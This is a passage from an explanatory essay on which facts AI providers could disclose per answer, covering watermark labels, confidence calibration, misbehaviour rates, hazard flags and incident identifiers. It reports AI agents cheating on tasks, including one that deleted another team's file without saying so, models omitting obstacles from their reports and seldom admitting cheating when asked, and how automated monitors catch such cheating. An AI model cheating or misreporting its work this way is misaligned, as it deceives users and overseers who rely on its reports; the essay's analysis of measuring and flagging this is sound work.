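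Readers can't act on a mark they never see. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) calls this "Machine-Only Transparency" and points out that a friend who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from it. This is a fair criticism of the mark on its own, but it would matter less if messaging apps, search engines and social networks read the marks and displayed a label.

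Experiments suggest that visible labels change people's trust in some situations but not others. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. People rated a headline as less accurate when it was labeled "AI-generated", even if it was true or a human had written it. A "false" label lowered ratings about three times as much. Many participants assumed the "AI-generated" label meant that AI had written the whole article without supervision. Labeling human writing that AI had only lightly edited could therefore damage trust for no good reason.

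Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy, telling some that an AI had written it and others that a human expert had. About 95% of those who saw a label believed it. The arguments shifted opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the label made no significant difference. The label therefore worked as a way to tell people where the text came from, but not as a way to protect them from persuasion.

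Partial labelling can also make unlabelled content look more trustworthy. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that when they put warnings on some false headlines, people became more likely to believe the false headlines that had no warning. AI labels could have a similar effect if readers assume that anything unlabelled is human-made or genuine.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score varies between answers, and a reader can easily act on one by looking up a doubtful claim. Its value depends on calibration, which means that the stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with these scores:

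| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 60% |

The model is right 71% of the time, but its average confidence is 80%. Researchers often summarise the problem with the expected calibration error, which averages the gap in each row, weighted by the number of answers:

0.4 × 15 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 9 percentage points

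The overconfidence is worst in the top row, where readers are least likely to check. A useful score needs a low calibration error, but it also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If the model put 71% on every answer, its calibration error would be zero, but the score wouldn't help anyone tell a good answer from a bad one.

A long answer needs more than one confidence score. If it makes ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. A single score of 95% is ambiguous unless the provider explains whether it applies to the main conclusion or to every sentence.

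Most of the published research covers models from 2025 or earlier, which were usually overconfident. Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) asked several models to answer short factual questions and state their confidence. Answers given with higher confidence were more accurate, but the models consistently overstated their confidence. Training can make this worse. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that the model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after the first stage of training, but much less so after the later stages that made it a better assistant.

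Adam Kalai and colleagues (2025), also mostly at OpenAI, blame part of the problem on tests that give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Developers who compete on these tests therefore have a reason to build models that guess.

Repeating the question gives a better estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times and found that answers a model gave more often were more likely to be right. But asking 100 times would use roughly 100 times the energy, so a provider that wanted to report a low energy figure would have a reason not to do it. Repetition also can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

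Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated how accurate language models were when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The wording used to express uncertainty also affects how people use an answer. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still followed some of its wrong answers. Phrases such as "it's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. Plain words may therefore help more than a percentage, at least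 for people who aren't used to probabilities.

An outsider can't check a confidence score from one answer, because a claim given 60% confidence could be true or false even if the score is accurate. Checking the scores takes hundreds of answers with known results. Calibration can also differ between subjects, so a model with reliable scores in history might have poor ones in law. A provider that prints scores should publish a table like the one above for each major subject, and independent testers should repeat the measurements. Without that record, a confidence score could be worse than none, because it can lead readers to mistake a guess for a measurement.

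### Misbehaviour rates

Risk is harder to state per answer. Testers usually measure misbehaviour by running a model many times and counting how often something goes wrong, which gives a rate for the model. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example, in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

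| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

(The figures for Anthropic's models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash are from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).)

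This helps someone choose an agent. But if OpenAI printed "0.8%" under every answer from GPT-6.2 Astra, the number would be the same whether the agent had done the job properly or had just deleted someone's file, so it would be most misleading when the user needed a warning.

A model's cheating rate also depends on the instructions used in the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three versions of the instructions. The strictest version listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure. It reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% of runs overall, but four models cheated more under stricter instructions. A label based on one set of instructions could therefore be wrong for a customer who uses another.

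The method of counting matters just as much. The US standards agency NIST found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of security exercises. Kouremetis later found that, with ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task honestly only 26.1% of the time. About 15% of runs were therefore passes that involved cheating, roughly 50 times NIST's figure, although the models and conditions differed. NIST warns that its counts show what its tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model.

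Small differences between models that rarely cheat may be due to chance. In a test of 500 independent runs, a cheating rate of 0.8% would mean four cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2%. Such a test couldn't distinguish GPT-6.2 Astra from GPT-6.2 Sol, but it could easily distinguish both from Grok 4.7.

A model's written assurance about its own answer would deserve little trust, because models that cheat often don't disclose it when asked. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that all five cheated, at rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. When the testers asked the models about it afterwards, their replies acknowledged wrongdoing less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI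 model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

### Why harms don't add up like watt-hours

A thousand answers that use 0.3 Wh each use 300 Wh in total. But if an agent cheats in 0.8% of jobs, that rate describes the jobs as a group, not the amount of dishonesty in each one. The same rate could reassure one user and worry another, depending on how many jobs they give the agent. Someone who gives it 100 independent jobs has about a 55% chance that it will cheat at least once. A company that gives it 10,000 jobs a day should expect about 80 cases daily, if the rate in Gray Swan's scenarios also holds for real work.

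Rates also don't measure how bad each case is. An agent that takes a shortcut in a spreadsheet counts the same as one that deletes a hospital's records. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the Institute's warning that harm could grow as models become more capable, even at the same cheating rate. More capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes a similar concern that cheating on minor tasks is a bad sign for important ones.

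Combining several hazards into one score makes this worse. Gray Swan reports them separately. For GPT-6.2 Astra, attacks on its safeguards obtained help with chemical weapons in 1.4% of attempts and with biological weapons in 2.9%. The average of these figures and the cheating rate is 1.7%, but that isn't the rate of any real event. To produce a meaningful total, someone would have to decide how many deleted files are as bad as one successful request for help with a biological weapon.

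Tests may miss very rare harms entirely. If 10,000 runs produce no harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 2.5 billion queries a day would produce about 750,000 harmful cases. A label reading "no harm found in testing" would be true, but many readers would take it to mean that harm was impossible.

Some harms come from many answers together. Suppose 1,000 companies use code from the same model, and each company's code has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw. If the flaws are independent, about ten companies will have one. If every company has the same code, there is a 99% chance that none has a flaw and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do, in which case one attacker could break into all of them. The expected number of companies with a flaw is ten in both cases, and each answer would carry the same 1% label.

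Someone can also spread a dangerous project over dozens of questions, none of which deserves a warning by itself. In the Hugging Face incident, many agents acted as a group, so a separate risk score for each agent's messages could have missed the danger. A provider has to look for these patterns across whole accounts and groups of agents.

### Flags and incident records

A provider could still give useful information about risk on individual answers by flagging specific problems it detects, such as a link that doesn't work, a quotation that isn't in the cited source, a software package with a known security flaw, or an agent that deleted files outside its own folder. These problems vary between answers, software can detect them at the time, and the user can act on them. Someone with access to the same link, source or log can also check the flag.

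Flags could also cover what an agent leaves out of its report. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on "blocker deception". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) describes two tests in which the new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Ordinary software could compare the agent's final message with the record of failed commands and warn the user about any failures the message omits, without relying on the model's honesty.

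For less obvious problems, a provider would need an automated monitor. UK AISI uses one that reads a model's reasoning and actions and labels both single actions and whole runs. The monitor can miss cases, so the Institute treats its rates as lower limits. A simple calculation shows how such errors would affect a flag. Suppose a monitor catches 75% of cheating and wrongly flags 2% of honest runs:

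| Out of 1,000 runs | Model that cheats in 0.8% | Model that cheats in 62.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with cheating | 8 | 628 |
| Correct flags | 6 | 471 |
| False alarms | 20 | 7 |
| Chance that a flagged run involved cheating | 23% | 99% |
| Chance that an unflagged run involved cheating | 0.2% | 30% |

For the better model, the chance of cheating is 0.8% overall but 23% when there is a flag, which is a good reason to check the work. But most flags would be false alarms, and users might learn to ignore them. For the worse model, the chance of cheating is still 30% when there is no flag. Users therefore need the model's overall rate as well as the flag, and a missing flag shouldn't appear as a green tick or the word "safe".

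An identifier on each answer would help with problems that nobody notices until later. Medicines carry a batch number for this reason. The manufacturer can use it to trace a bad batch, though it doesn't show the patient how risky the medicine is. Many AI services already return an identifier to developers. If the provider stored the model version, settings, tools and monitor results under that identifier, an investigator could find out what had happened when a user reported a harmful answer. The provider could also look for other answers with the same fault.

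Public collections of incidents show why identifiers would be useful. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from sources such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model sorted them and rated 121 (3.4%) as severe. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many runs went well, so they don't show how often agents misbehave. With identifiers, investigators could match reports to the provider's logs, remove duplicates and compare the number of incidents with the number of runs.

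Storing records creates a privacy risk because prompts can contain medical details or trade secrets. Some business customers also pay for services that keep no data. A provider could keep the technical details and delete the text after a short time, unless someone reported a problem. That would make some investigations impossible, but investigators could still see which model and settings were used.

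The table applies the six questions to each candidate and suggests where the information would be most useful.

| Fact | Varies between answers? | Measurable at the time? | Adds up? | Comparable between providers? | Can outsiders check it? | Can readers act on it? | Best place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Yes | Yes, with a sharing rule | Yes | With a common boundary | With access to meters | Yes, mostly for heavy use | Answer and yearly total |
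| Tokens | Yes | Yes | Within one model | No | Not the hidden ones | Yes, mainly developers | Answer |
| Reasoning effort | If the setting changes | Yes | No | No | Hardly | Yes | Answer |
| Model version | If the app switches models | Yes | No | As a key to test results | Partly | Yes | Answer |
| Training compute | No | Known in advance | Not across answers | Roughly | With access to records | Hardly | Model page and regulator |
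| AI origin | Only between AI and human content | Yes | No | With a common standard | With a detector, if the text is long enough | If an app shows the mark | Inside the content |
| Confidence score | Yes | Only as an estimate | No | After the same test | Over many answers | Yes | Answer, with a published record of accuracy |
| Misbehaviour rate | No | No, only in tests | No | On the same test | Yes, by repeating the test | When choosing a model | Model page |
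| Flag for a specific hazard | Yes | If software can detect it | As a count | With common definitions | From sources or logs | Yes | Answer |
| Incident identifier | Yes | Yes | No | Not needed | With access to logs | Yes, by reporting a problem | Data field |
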